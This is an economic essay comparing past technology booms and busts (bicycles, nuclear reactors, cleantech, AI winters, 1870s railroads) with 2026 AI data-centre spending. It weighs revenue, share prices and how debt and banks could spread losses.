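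In *Who Wins and Loses in a Bubble?*, Quinn and Turner (2025) compared the shareholder registers of 25 failed British cycle companies before and after share prices peaked. Directors and people in the bicycle trade had sold many of their shares. Shareholding had grown most noticeably among "gentlemen", men rich enough not to work, especially those living near a stock exchange. The people left holding these shares were mostly active traders with time and money, rather than the novices Goldfarb and Kirsch expect to drive a bubble.

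### American reactors that ran and reactors that nobody finished

American utilities ordered 259 nuclear reactors and cancelled 124 of them, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Orders peaked at 42 in 1973, fell to four in 1975 and stopped after 1978. Utilities placed these orders because they expected electricity demand to keep growing quickly, so this was a building boom without a share bubble.

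Utilities had already placed their last reactor order and cancelled 53 reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which people often blame for the collapse. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined the first 100 cancellations. Utilities cited lower demand forecasts in about half of them, trouble raising money in 44 and changing regulations in 37 (they could give several reasons). The accident made the regulatory problem worse, since the government then stopped issuing operating licences for ten months.

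Utilities had spent about $10 billion on those 100 reactors. Regulators usually made electricity customers and taxpayers bear most of the cost, so investors lost less than in the railway busts and the public lost more. The 1983 study also found that many of the cancelled reactors would have been worth finishing, because they could have replaced power stations that burned expensive oil and gas. The owners of half-built railways in the 1840s had similar reasons to continue and mostly did, but utilities could improve their finances immediately by stopping.

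The reactors that utilities finished turned out to be very useful. Because construction took so long, the number in operation kept rising until 1990, when it reached 112. By 2002 there were eight fewer, but they produced 35% more electricity. Operators had raised output from 66% of the theoretical maximum to 90%. The extra electricity equaled the 1990 output of 39 average reactors.

Running reactors and building them require different skills. *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*, a 1984 report, counted about 90,000 people in the American nuclear industry. About half ran and maintained reactors, and the others designed them or made their parts. The report advised companies to prepare for three to five years without orders, and possibly for five or more lean years after that. Nobody started building a new reactor in the United States between 1977 and 2013, according to the World Nuclear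 Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*.

When reactor construction resumed, at sites including the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the industry had to train workers and rebuild its supply chain. The Department of Energy says more than 30,000 workers have been trained and Vogtle's Unit 4 cost about 20% less to build than Unit 3. Some of that difference reflects the cost of relearning how to build reactors. The rest probably comes from solving the problems of a new design, which would have cost money even with the old workforce.

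Interest in nuclear power has since recovered. The Department of Energy's *Advanced Nuclear Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* (2024) notes that owners were closing reactors in 2022 but by 2024 were planning to restart closed ones, as forecasts of electricity demand rose. Utilities told the department that they valued having a finished design, a supply chain and trained workers.

### The clean-technology boom and cheap solar power

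Venture capital firms put more than $25 billion into clean-technology start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and got back less than half of it, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues, 2017). The Clean Energy Trust, a non-profit investor, reports that 16 new companies raised $123 million in their first rounds of funding in 2006, while more than 100 raised nearly $1 billion in 2008. After 2009, investors funded barely 25 new companies a year. Over 90% of the companies funded after 2007 failed to return the money invested in them, according to E&E News' *Venture capital 'broken' for clean energy*.

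The financial crisis of 2008 hurt every kind of start-up, so these losses might not have been specific to clean technology. Gaddy and colleagues therefore compared clean-technology companies with every software and medical-technology company that first received venture capital in the same years, as described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why the Silicon Valley Model Failed Cleantech*. Clean technology offered dismal returns for the risk, mainly because of companies developing new materials, chemistries or processes, which never managed to manufacture on a large scale.

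Solar power still became cheap, with panel prices falling by roughly 90% between 2009 and 2020, but the clean technology start-ups Solyndra and Nanosolar left other companies very little to use when they failed. They had bet on new kinds of panel, and the panels that became cheap were the conventional silicon ones they were trying to replace.

Government policy and Chinese manufacturing did much more to make solar power cheap. Germany and other countries guaranteed solar producers a high price for their electricity, which created a large market before the panels could compete without help. Chinese companies built enormous factories to supply it, often with loans from state banks and support from local governments. They soon built too many factories, and in 2013 the main subsidiary of Suntech, which had recently been the world's largest panel maker, went bankrupt.

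Overinvestment therefore helped make solar power cheap, but it happened in Chinese factories and relied heavily on public support. Later buyers of panels and electricity gained the most. German consumers bore much of the cost, paying for many of the early subsidies through their bills.

### How deep was the AI winter of the 1970s?

People in AI call a period of lost funding and interest an *AI winter*. The usual account is that there were two, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, and that the first was largely caused by a report by the British mathematician Sir James Lighthill. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the first one didn't really happen.

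Britain's Science Research Council commissioned James Lighthill's 1973 report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's main centre for AI. Lighthill supported practical work on automation and research into how the brain works, but opposed funding attempts to combine the two in a general science of machine intelligence. Also in 1973, the US Congress barred DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from paying for work without a direct military purpose. DARPA had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at two universities, so a change in its rules could do the field a lot of damage.

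Histories by AI researchers such as Michael Wooldridge describe how British support collapsed after the report, and suggest that the report led funders elsewhere to ask harder questions. Haigh thinks it is unclear whether an attack on one controversial laboratory had such wide effects. He also notes that membership of the main American AI society, a special interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. References to AI in books became more common over the same period.

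These figures are good evidence that interest in AI kept growing, but they don't measure funding. Joining a society cost little, so membership could grow even in a year when laboratories lost their grants. Haigh suggests that the best-known laboratories may have suffered while AI spread to many other universities. Researchers at those laboratories were also the most likely to write memoirs, which would explain why histories of the whole field reflect their experience. On this evidence, the 1970s were a severe setback for Edinburgh and perhaps for a few American laboratories, but AI as a field was still expanding.

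### Expert systems and the collapse after 1987

Historians broadly agree that AI slumped in the late 1980s, after a boom in expert systems. Specialists called knowledge engineers built these systems by interviewing a human expert and turning the answers into rules. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the most famous expert system, XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to work out which parts a customer's order needed. XCON started with 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

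Governments paid for much of the boom. Japan had announced an ambitious computing programme, and American researchers warned that the United States would fall behind Japan unless it made a similar effort. DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and one of its test cases was a self-driving military vehicle. At a conference in 1984, the computer scientist Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the vehicle failed, start-ups closed, funding disappeared and everyone renamed their research projects. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its money to high-performance computing. Most of the rest of McDermott's scenario had also happened by the end of the decade.

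Expert systems failed commercially because they were expensive to maintain. By 1989, DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain the rules and software of its expert systems. At $200,000 each per year, probably a high estimate for 1989, they would have cost about $12 million a year, well below the savings DEC reported. But a company with a tenth of DEC's savings and half its staff would have lost about $2 million a year. Most buyers also struggled to find staff, because the boom had raised wages for people who knew AI.

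Start-ups began selling *relational databases*, which store information in linked tables, at about the same time as expert systems. These databases also came out of ambitious university and industrial research. Companies everywhere came to depend on them, and Oracle, the best-known supplier, became one of the world's most successful businesses. So a bad decade for software doesn't fully explain the collapse of expert systems.

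The rival companies Lisp Machines Inc. and Symbolics, both founded by people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Ordinary workstations soon ran Lisp well enough at a lower price, so hardly anyone had a reason to keep buying the special computers. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993, but programmers still use Lisp.

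Other parts of the work survived under different names. DARPA's speech-recognition research progressed well, and later self-driving vehicles built on work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon University. Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge as rules, moved to a private company in 1994 and has grown to 30 million rules, though it never became the general reasoning system its founder had hoped for.

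This winter looks deeper by some measures than by others. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and the rate was still falling. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. But in 1991 the main American computing societies listed AI and robotics as one of ten subjects that every computer science student should learn. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

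### Whether lean years helped neural networks

Today's AI descends mainly from *neural networks*, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simulated neurons. During the boom in expert systems, most AI researchers took little interest in neural networks. Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences of her 1983 textbook, and Patrick Winston of MIT didn't mention them in his, which was the leading textbook.

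The slump may have helped by weakening this consensus. According to a summary of another of Haigh's articles in Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, AI became more varied once people lost faith in the dominant approaches. If so, the bust was useful because it made alternatives look less eccentric after the boom had directed money, students and jobs towards one method.

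The timing only partly supports this. The revival of neural networks began in the 1980s, while expert systems were still booming, so the crash can't have started it. Because "AI" had come to mean programs built from rules, researchers called their work machine learning or pattern recognition. Banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, long before AI became fashionable again.

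Neural networks returned to prominence in the 2010s, when researchers had much more computing power and data. Both came largely from other industries. Graphics chips had improved for video games, and the web had produced huge collections of images. More money for AI could have bought some of that computing power earlier. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a project with 100 times the budget can run the same experiment about 13 years sooner. But a 2012 experiment run in 1999 would have lacked most of the images. The lean years probably delayed neural networks somewhat, but by less than the 25 years between the crash and the revival.

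### Conditions for recovery

In these cases, low running costs largely determined whether people kept using what they already had. Companies' decisions to build more depended on other conditions, above all whether new units were getting cheaper or better.

| Case | Cheap to keep using | Technical progress after the bust | Skills | Public support | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles, Britain | Yes | Prices fell steadily | Survived | Little | About 10 years |
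| Bicycles, United States | Yes | Prices fell | Partly lost | Little | Not by 1914 |
| Nuclear power, United States | Yes | Better operation, costlier construction | Operators stayed, builders left | Mixed | 36 years until new construction |
| Solar power | Yes | Prices fell by about 90% | Grew, mainly in China | Strong | Use kept growing |
| Expert systems | No | Slow | Scarce and expensive | Withdrawn | None |
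| Neural networks | Yes, for small ones | Strong, helped by better chips | Survived in small groups | Some | About 25 years |

Existing nuclear reactors were cheap to operate and worth running for decades, but utilities found new ones too expensive or too risky to order. With expert systems, even the existing products were hard to maintain, because someone had to revise the rules whenever the business changed.

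Falling prices weren't always enough to keep a technology in wide use either. American bicycles became cheaper and still lost most of their adult customers to cars, just as Lisp machines lost theirs to ordinary workstations. A technology therefore also needs to remain more attractive than its substitutes, or its makers need to at least find customers who can't afford those substitutes, as British bicycle makers did.

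The evidence on public support is mixed. Solar power probably wouldn't have become cheap so soon without it, while the British bicycle trade recovered with almost none. American nuclear power had government backing for research and still stalled, partly because other government decisions slowed construction. Support seems to matter most when a technology is improving quickly but can't yet pay for itself. DARPA's funding cuts after 1987 hurt AI more than similar cuts would have hurt the bicycle trade, because AI had few paying customers to replace the money.

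Skills are easier to preserve when a technology still provides some paid work. Nuclear operators kept their jobs because the reactors kept running, and British bicycle mechanics could move into motorcycles and cars. Reactor builders had no comparable work at home, and by 2013 even an engineer who was 30 when construction last started would have been 66.

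## AI spending, revenue and use in 2026 compared with earlier booms

Estimates of American spending on AI range from 0.8% to 3.6% of GDP, mostly because they count different things. The lowest would make the spending similar to that of the telecoms boom of the 1990s, and the highest would make it the largest building boom in the country's history. The data centres already running seem to earn more than they cost, but companies have committed to so many more that revenue has to grow very fast to pay for them.

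### What the spending figures count

The lowest estimate, about 0.8% of GDP in early 2026, comes from *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It covers only US spending on data-centre construction, networking equipment and computers. Because ordinary offices also buy computers, Epoch AI projects the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases forward and counts only purchases above that trend.

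Wachter and Wachter start from company accounts instead. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's owner Alphabet were due to spend $755 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, or 2.4% of American GDP. The ratio is approximate because the companies also build abroad and some of the money pays for things like Amazon's warehouses.

A rough adjustment closes most of the gap. The same five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the AI boom. The adjustment assumes that they still spend this much on other purposes and that 70% of the rest is spent in the United States, the share Epoch AI assumes for networking equipment. AI spending then comes to about 0.5% of GDP in 2025 and 1.3% in 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 0.8% for early 2026 falls between the two, as expected if spending was rising quickly.

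The research firm TS Lombard expects a higher American share. It forecast $800 billion of AI spending worldwide in 2026, more than 80% of it in the United States (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). That is at least $640 billion, or 2% of American GDP.

The highest spending figures are projections. In March 2026, *Financing the AI Buildout*, by the Columbia finance professor Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), put the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at $8.2 billion. Developers had announced or planned as much as 200 gigawatts of capacity, which would cost $8.2 trillion at the same cost per megawatt. Spread over eight years, that would be 2.8% of GDP a year if GDP grew by 5% annually.

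In September Van Nieuwerburgh revised the paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, and raised the average to 3.63% of GDP, or $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. He now expects slightly less capacity, 183 gigawatts, to open by 2032, but also counts money spent by then on data centres that will open later. At the March price, 183 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion, so these later projects probably account for most of the other $2.8 trillion.

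Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, attributes lower figures of 3.22% and $9 trillion to the Brookings paper. But the September draft and Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), published in October, give 3.63%. Both pairs of numbers imply almost the same GDP, so the lower pair may come from another version of the same calculation.

| Estimate | Share of US GDP | Period | What it counts |
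|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 0.8% | Early 2026 | Data-centre construction, networking and above-trend computer purchases in the US |
| TS Lombard | 2% | 2026, forecast | AI and data-centre infrastructure in the US |
| Wachter and Wachter | 2.4% | 2026, forecast | Everything five companies build or buy, worldwide |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, March | 2.8% | Average for 2025–2032, projected | 200 gigawatts of US data centres |
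| Van Nieuwerburgh, September | 3.63% | Average for 2025–2032, projected | 183 gigawatts, plus work on later projects |

### Larger than the railroads?

Van Nieuwerburgh compares the projections with average spending in earlier American booms. The historical figures also changed between the two versions. The September figures below come from EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), except the electrification figure, which comes from a chart in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

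| Boom | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | 0.5% |
| Telecoms | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.10% (1996–2003) |
| AI | 2.8% (2025–2032) | 3.63% (2025–2032) |

These comparisons are rough, since the estimate for electrification halved in six months. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings that the historical estimates are calculated on different bases and that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock.

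The bigger problem is that the table compares what earlier builders spent with what AI companies may spend. In Van Nieuwerburgh's model, developers never finish 227 of the 527 gigawatts in the pipeline. British railway companies left about half of their authorised mileage unbuilt, so it's reasonable to expect many cancellations, though nobody knows how many. So far, AI spending has been comparable to the telecoms boom, which Wachter and Wachter estimate peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. It will pass the railroads only if most of the planned construction goes ahead. Even then, it would be a smaller share of the economy than British railway investment in 1847, which was roughly 7% of national income by Odlyzko's figures.

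AI spending as a share of GDP also doesn't show how much the spending adds to American output. When a company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000. Statisticians subtract imports, so GDP stays the same. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) found that AI investment contributed much less to growth in 2025 excluding imported hardware. For the same reason, a collapse in AI investment would reduce American GDP by less than the headline spending figures suggest, and some of the loss would fall on Asian chipmakers.

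### Whether revenue covers the cost

In the telecoms boom, capacity grew about 500-fold in four years while demand grew fourfold. AI data centres are much busier than those networks were. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue equals 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service.

The estimate is sensitive to how long the chips last, because the yearly cost includes part of the original purchase price. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, of which $28 billion is for computing equipment. If the equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts 20, that comes to about $6.3 billion a year. If the equipment lasts only three years, it comes to $10 billion. Revenue equal to 143% of the first figure is only 90% of the second. (Adding electricity and staff would make the drop smaller.)

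Warren and Gildea also calculate that revenue has to grow by 64% a year to cover the data centres to which companies have committed for the next two years. Compounded, that is:

$$1.64^2 \approx 2.69$$

So revenue has to rise from $143 to about $385 for every $100 of today's yearly cost. If "cover" means breaking even, the yearly cost of data centres will nearly quadruple. The table shows what happens if revenue grows at other rates and the companies build everything they have committed to.

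| Revenue growth per year | Revenue after two years (today = 100) | Share of yearly cost covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 37% |
| 25% | 156 | 58% |
| 50% | 225 | 84% |
| 64% | 269 | 100% |
| 100% | 400 | 149% |

The current surplus is therefore weak evidence about the data centres still to come. British railway dividends also held up until the new lines opened in the late 1840s and then fell by more than half.

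Companies could also build less. Warren and Gildea point out that they can still cut undelivered chip orders. The investor Gaurav Rastogi is less sure, and in *Dead Load* (2026) he counts purchase commitments among the sums that the biggest companies must pay whatever happens to demand. If most of the orders are binding, slower growth will leave the companies with more capacity than they can pay for.

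Growth of 64% a year is plausible. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). But Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. Growth of 64% a year would have added about 9%, or over $4 billion, in that time. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months of rounded figures can't establish a trend, and OpenAI may be losing customers to competitors whose revenue also pays for data centres.

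### Longer-term revenue targets

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia has a well-known rule of thumb that a dollar spent on data centres has to bring in about two dollars from the final customers, because the companies that rent the computing power need a profit margin too. Capital Ethiopia (2026) reports Cahn's estimate that about $750 billion of spending in 2026 needs $1.5 trillion of revenue over the life of the equipment, whereas Rastogi applies the rule to $700 billion and gets $1.4 trillion *a year*.

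Both can be right. If the equipment lasts five years, $1.5 trillion spread over its life is $300 billion a year. But if companies spend another $750 billion every year, then after five years they have five sets of equipment, each requiring $300 billion a year in revenue, or $1.5 trillion a year. Rastogi's figure is therefore what the industry would need after several years of spending at this rate, and is too high as a test of revenue in 2026.

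Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the AI industry needs $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn the expected return. According to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026), this would require growth of roughly 80% a year from the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. The $100 billion excludes what Google, Microsoft and others earn from AI. If the whole industry already earns $200 billion, the required growth falls to about 63% a year. If the American economy grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, $3.7 trillion would be about 9% of its GDP in 2032, though foreign customers would pay part of it.

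### Revenue that comes from investors

Sceptics doubt the revenue figures as well as the forecasts. The consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2025) described a plan for the chipmaker Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend the money on data centres that run on Nvidia's chips. It found that OpenAI had similar circular deals with AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave.

If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales. The chips are real, but no outside customer has paid for anything yet. The deal may still work out well if customers arrive later, but until then the sales are poor evidence of demand. UUNet's traffic figures were poor evidence for much the same reason, since the company counted its own cables as traffic.

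The revenue of data-centre owners has the same weakness, since some of it comes from AI developers that are themselves losing money. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the nine months before its flotation. Net losses can include non-cash accounting charges, so this figure may be a poor measure of how the business is running. A lot of OpenAI's spending is on future models, so it could be making money on its current customers. But if investors stopped funding it, it would have to cut its spending by about half, and data-centre owners would lose some revenue.

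Carpinelli and colleagues are more optimistic, estimating in January 2026 that new data centres would pay for themselves quickly at current prices and rates of use. But those prices may fall, because computing power is expensive while it is scarce, and the companies are building to end the scarcity. The price of long-distance bandwidth fell by more than 90% after telecoms companies built extra capacity.

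### What the companies seem to believe

Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI would have to become for the planned spending to make sense. In their model, a company buys equipment until the last unit only just pays for itself. The amount of capital it wants, $K$, is then proportional to its productivity:

$$\frac{K_{\text{after}}}{K_{\text{before}}} = \frac{z_{\text{after}}}{z_{\text{before}}}$$

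The AI sector's productivity, $z$, has to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the $1.09 trillion that Wachter and Wachter expect the five companies to spend in 2027. Jessica Wachter stressed in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* that this applies to AI capital, not the whole economy. She called 5% a typical increase.

In the mildest scenario, a productivity rise of this size adds five percentage points to GDP growth by 2030. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu looked at the tasks that AI can do and estimated that it would raise productivity by about 0.7 points over ten years. If he is roughly right, the companies are building far too much. AI has improved a lot since then, so his estimate may be too low, but Wachter and Wachter say that task-based studies using more recent data also give estimates well below their own.

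The model also assumes that companies spend only what they expect to earn back. Adames Acosta, Dowdy and colleagues (2026), in *Hutchins Roundup*, summarise research suggesting that companies competing to dominate AI may invest more than is good for society. Britain's railway companies overbuilt for a similar reason in the 1840s. If AI companies are doing the same, they are spending partly out of fear of each other, and the 2.7-fold figure overstates how much they expect from AI.

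### Use, output and what the models can do

More than a billion people use AI. Firms are also adopting it, large firms more than small ones, according to the US Census Bureau's regular survey. But that survey counts any firm that used AI in the previous two weeks, and Soto and colleagues cite other surveys in which most use remains shallow.

In experiments, AI consistently makes people faster at particular tasks, but the gains are much harder to see in whole industries. Soto and colleagues found that productivity grew faster in the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and information, but it was already growing faster there. Slow reorganisation could explain this gap, as with factory motors, but that isn't evidence that larger gains are coming.

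Programming offers the best evidence on whether AI increases output, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code wasn't simply bad, although developers told to double their output can also raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller changes.

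Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Releases could rise by 30% if, for example, writing code was 36% of the work on a release and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast. Deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it would take as long as before, so the whole release would take 77% of the original time. Downloads depend on whether people want another app, which faster coding doesn't change.

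The study probably understates the benefit, because downloads don't count software that companies write for their own use. The finding still matters for the boom because AI companies can sell a lot of coding help without their customers earning much more from it. Customers who don't see a return may eventually cut back.

Weak models don't explain these modest results. AI often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Studies of output also lag behind the technology,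 because the tools they cover are older than those on sale when the studies appear. But a mathematical breakthrough doesn't bring in the revenue needed to pay for data centres. Import AI, a newsletter, describes an estimate by economists, some of them at Anthropic, that American AI output was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing by 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. Most of that growth is more and better computation for the same money, whereas the companies building data centres need customers to spend more.

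### The share falls of autumn 2026

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). According to Rastogi, the main index of American chip shares fell by 12.25% that day, its worst day since March 2020, and was more than a third below its June peak. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187.

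Some AI shares fell, but Anthropic's rose overall. Although they dropped below their offer price of $83 within a week of the flotation, they were about 45% above it by 4 December, according to Fortune.

These falls are small compared with the dot-com crash, when the Nasdaq lost 77%, or the railway crash of the 1840s, when shares lost 64% over four years. Chip shares came close to the 40% fall that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash. But both earlier crashes took years, so a comparison after a few months may be too early.

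Even a much larger fall would not settle whether there was a bubble, because prices also fall when the outlook gets worse. In Greenspan's formula, the earnings that companies pay out, divided by the share price, equal the return investors demand minus the growth they expect. If that difference was 3% in October and then rose to about 3.4%, prices would fall by 12% with no change in current earnings. More expensive financing and political limits on construction could easily cause a change of that size, and investors would not have been foolish in October just because they hadn't foreseen the election result. For chip shares to fall by more than a third, as they did, the difference would have to rise to over 4.5%, which is harder to explain by news alone.

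A fall in share prices can also contribute to the poor results that seem to justify it. The big AI companies once paid for their data centres almost entirely from their earnings, but since late 2025 their spending has begun to exceed their operating cash flow, according to the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics (2026). Companies that raise money by selling shares get less for each share when prices are low, so they may have to cancel projects that would have been profitable.

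Revenue over the next two years will be better evidence than share prices. If it grows about 2.7-fold by late 2028, the data centres that companies have committed to will probably have been worth building, and much of the autumn's fall in share prices will look like an overreaction. If it grows by only half, the companies will have overinvested, unless they cancel many orders first. Overinvestment would make it more likely that there was a bubble but wouldn't prove it, since investors can price a risky technology correctly and still lose money.

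## Debt, banks and who bears the loss

If companies have built more data centres than customers will pay for, the harm to everyone else depends largely on who loses the money. Shareholders who lose money spend a little less, but a bank that loses the same amount may stop lending to shops and factories that have nothing to do with AI. Shareholders bore most of the losses from Britain's railway mania. American railroads depended on bonds, and their troubles in 1873 brought down one of the country's leading banks and helped to cause a long depression.

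### How losses spread to other industries

Any bust does some direct damage, because builders stop ordering materials and lay off workers. Debt can carry the damage much further:

1. The industry's revenue falls. A company without debt can respond by paying a smaller dividend.
2. A company with debt still owes the same interest. If it earns 10 a year and owes 8, a 30% fall in earnings makes it default.
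3. Its lenders seize its assets and sell them. When many lenders sell similar assets at once, prices fall, and other loans that relied on those assets as security become riskier.
4. The lenders' losses use up their capital. A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.
5. Banks that are short of capital lend less, even to sound firms in other industries. Those firms then cut back too.

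Banks can cut lending by many times the original loss. Suppose a group of banks holds 10 of capital for every 100 it lends, and has lent 100 to an industry that fails completely.

| | Before | After the loss | After cutting lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to the failed industry | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Loans to everyone else | 4,900 | 4,900 | 4,000 |
| Capital | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Capital per 100 lent | 10 | 8.2 | 10 |

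To get back to 10 per 100, the banks withdraw 900 from borrowers who had nothing to do with the failure. For a loss $L$ and capital of $k$ per unit lent, the general formula is:

$$\text{credit withdrawn} = L\left(\frac{1}{k} - 1\right)$$

If a single bank with 100 of capital had made all the bad loans, it would have no capital left, and its depositors would probably rush to withdraw their money.

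A loss of 100 has a much smaller effect when it falls on shareholders. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, gives the standard estimate in the institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*: people cut their spending by about two cents for every dollar they lose on shares. A loss of 100 therefore reduces spending by about 2. The 900 isn't directly comparable, because it is credit, not spending. It is also an upper limit, since banks may have spare capital or be able to raise more, and some borrowers will find other lenders, though all of this is hardest in a panic.

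Quinn and Turner, who studied the bicycle mania, also found that busts do less harm when banks are not involved. The dot-com crash fits this finding, and Bivens says it did limited damage because companies had raised money mostly by selling shares. Telecoms companies relied more on debt. Global Crossing's creditors lost nearly all their money, yet no banking crisis followed. The damage from a bust therefore seems to depend on who holds the debt as well as how much there is.

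However, housing may explain part of the difference. Banks lend heavily against houses, and Bivens notes that a dollar lost on housing reduces spending at least twice as much as a dollar lost on shares. A housing bust would therefore do more harm than an equal loss on shares, even if every bank survived.

### Jay Cooke and the crash of 1873

The American railroad network roughly doubled between 1865 and 1872, from 35,000 to 70,000 miles. Ahamed (2026) explains in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* that the railroads raised more than three-quarters of the money for this expansion by issuing bonds, because stock markets were still small. Construction spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, or nearly 5% of GDP.

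Many of the new lines duplicated others or ran through thinly populated states. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 railroad companies were paying dividends. A company can stop paying dividends without defaulting, but bondholders could see that most railroads had little money to spare.

Jay Cooke, the most prominent banker in the United States, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. European investors had paid for much of the earlier construction, but the war between France and Prussia in 1870 disrupted their markets for two years. The Rothschilds, who ran the world's largest bank, would handle American railroad bonds only with a US government guarantee, which Congress would never have approved. By early 1873 Cooke had raised $14 million, and the Northern Pacific had laid less than a third of its track.

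Cooke then lent the railroad money from his own bank. The bank's depositors could withdraw their money at any time, but the railroad could not repay the loan for years. On 18 September 1873 the big New York banks refused to lend him any more, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years a third of American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest, and railroads were building almost no new lines.

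Credit dried up before most of the railroads defaulted, so the crash did not simply follow the five steps in order. Railroads that might have survived with new loans could no longer get them. An industry that is still building is especially vulnerable to a loss of credit, because an unfinished line needs new money every month and earns almost nothing.

The American economy contracted for 65 months, from October 1873 to March 1879, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research, compared with 43 months for the contraction that began in 1929. The railroads were only one cause, since Vienna's stock market had crashed in May 1873 and prices kept falling for years.

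Ahamed counts three booms and busts in American railroad construction between 1869 and 1896, including smaller booms in 1881 and 1893. Bankrupt lines mostly kept running. Courts appointed receivers, who operated the trains while bondholders negotiated. The bondholders often accepted lower interest or exchanged their bonds for shares. The Northern Pacific went bankrupt in 1875, reorganised, and completed its line in 1883.

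Reorganisation saved the track, but Ahamed estimates that the crash set the network back by five years. Railroads may still have arrived sooner overall if the boom had brought construction forward by more than that.

### Who owns a data centre?

Big cloud companies used to own most of their data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how they now also rent data centres from developers, property companies and infrastructure funds. The owners borrow against the future rent, and lenders accept this because tenants such as Microsoft and Amazon have strong credit ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating in March 2026, so they relied on the big cloud companies' credit by renting computing power from them.

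Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the hyperscalers' additional computing needs will cost about $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028. Outside investors would provide more than half. About 40% of the total would be debt: roughly $800 billion of private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks), $200 billion of corporate debt and $150 billion of securities that pay out from rents and similar income.

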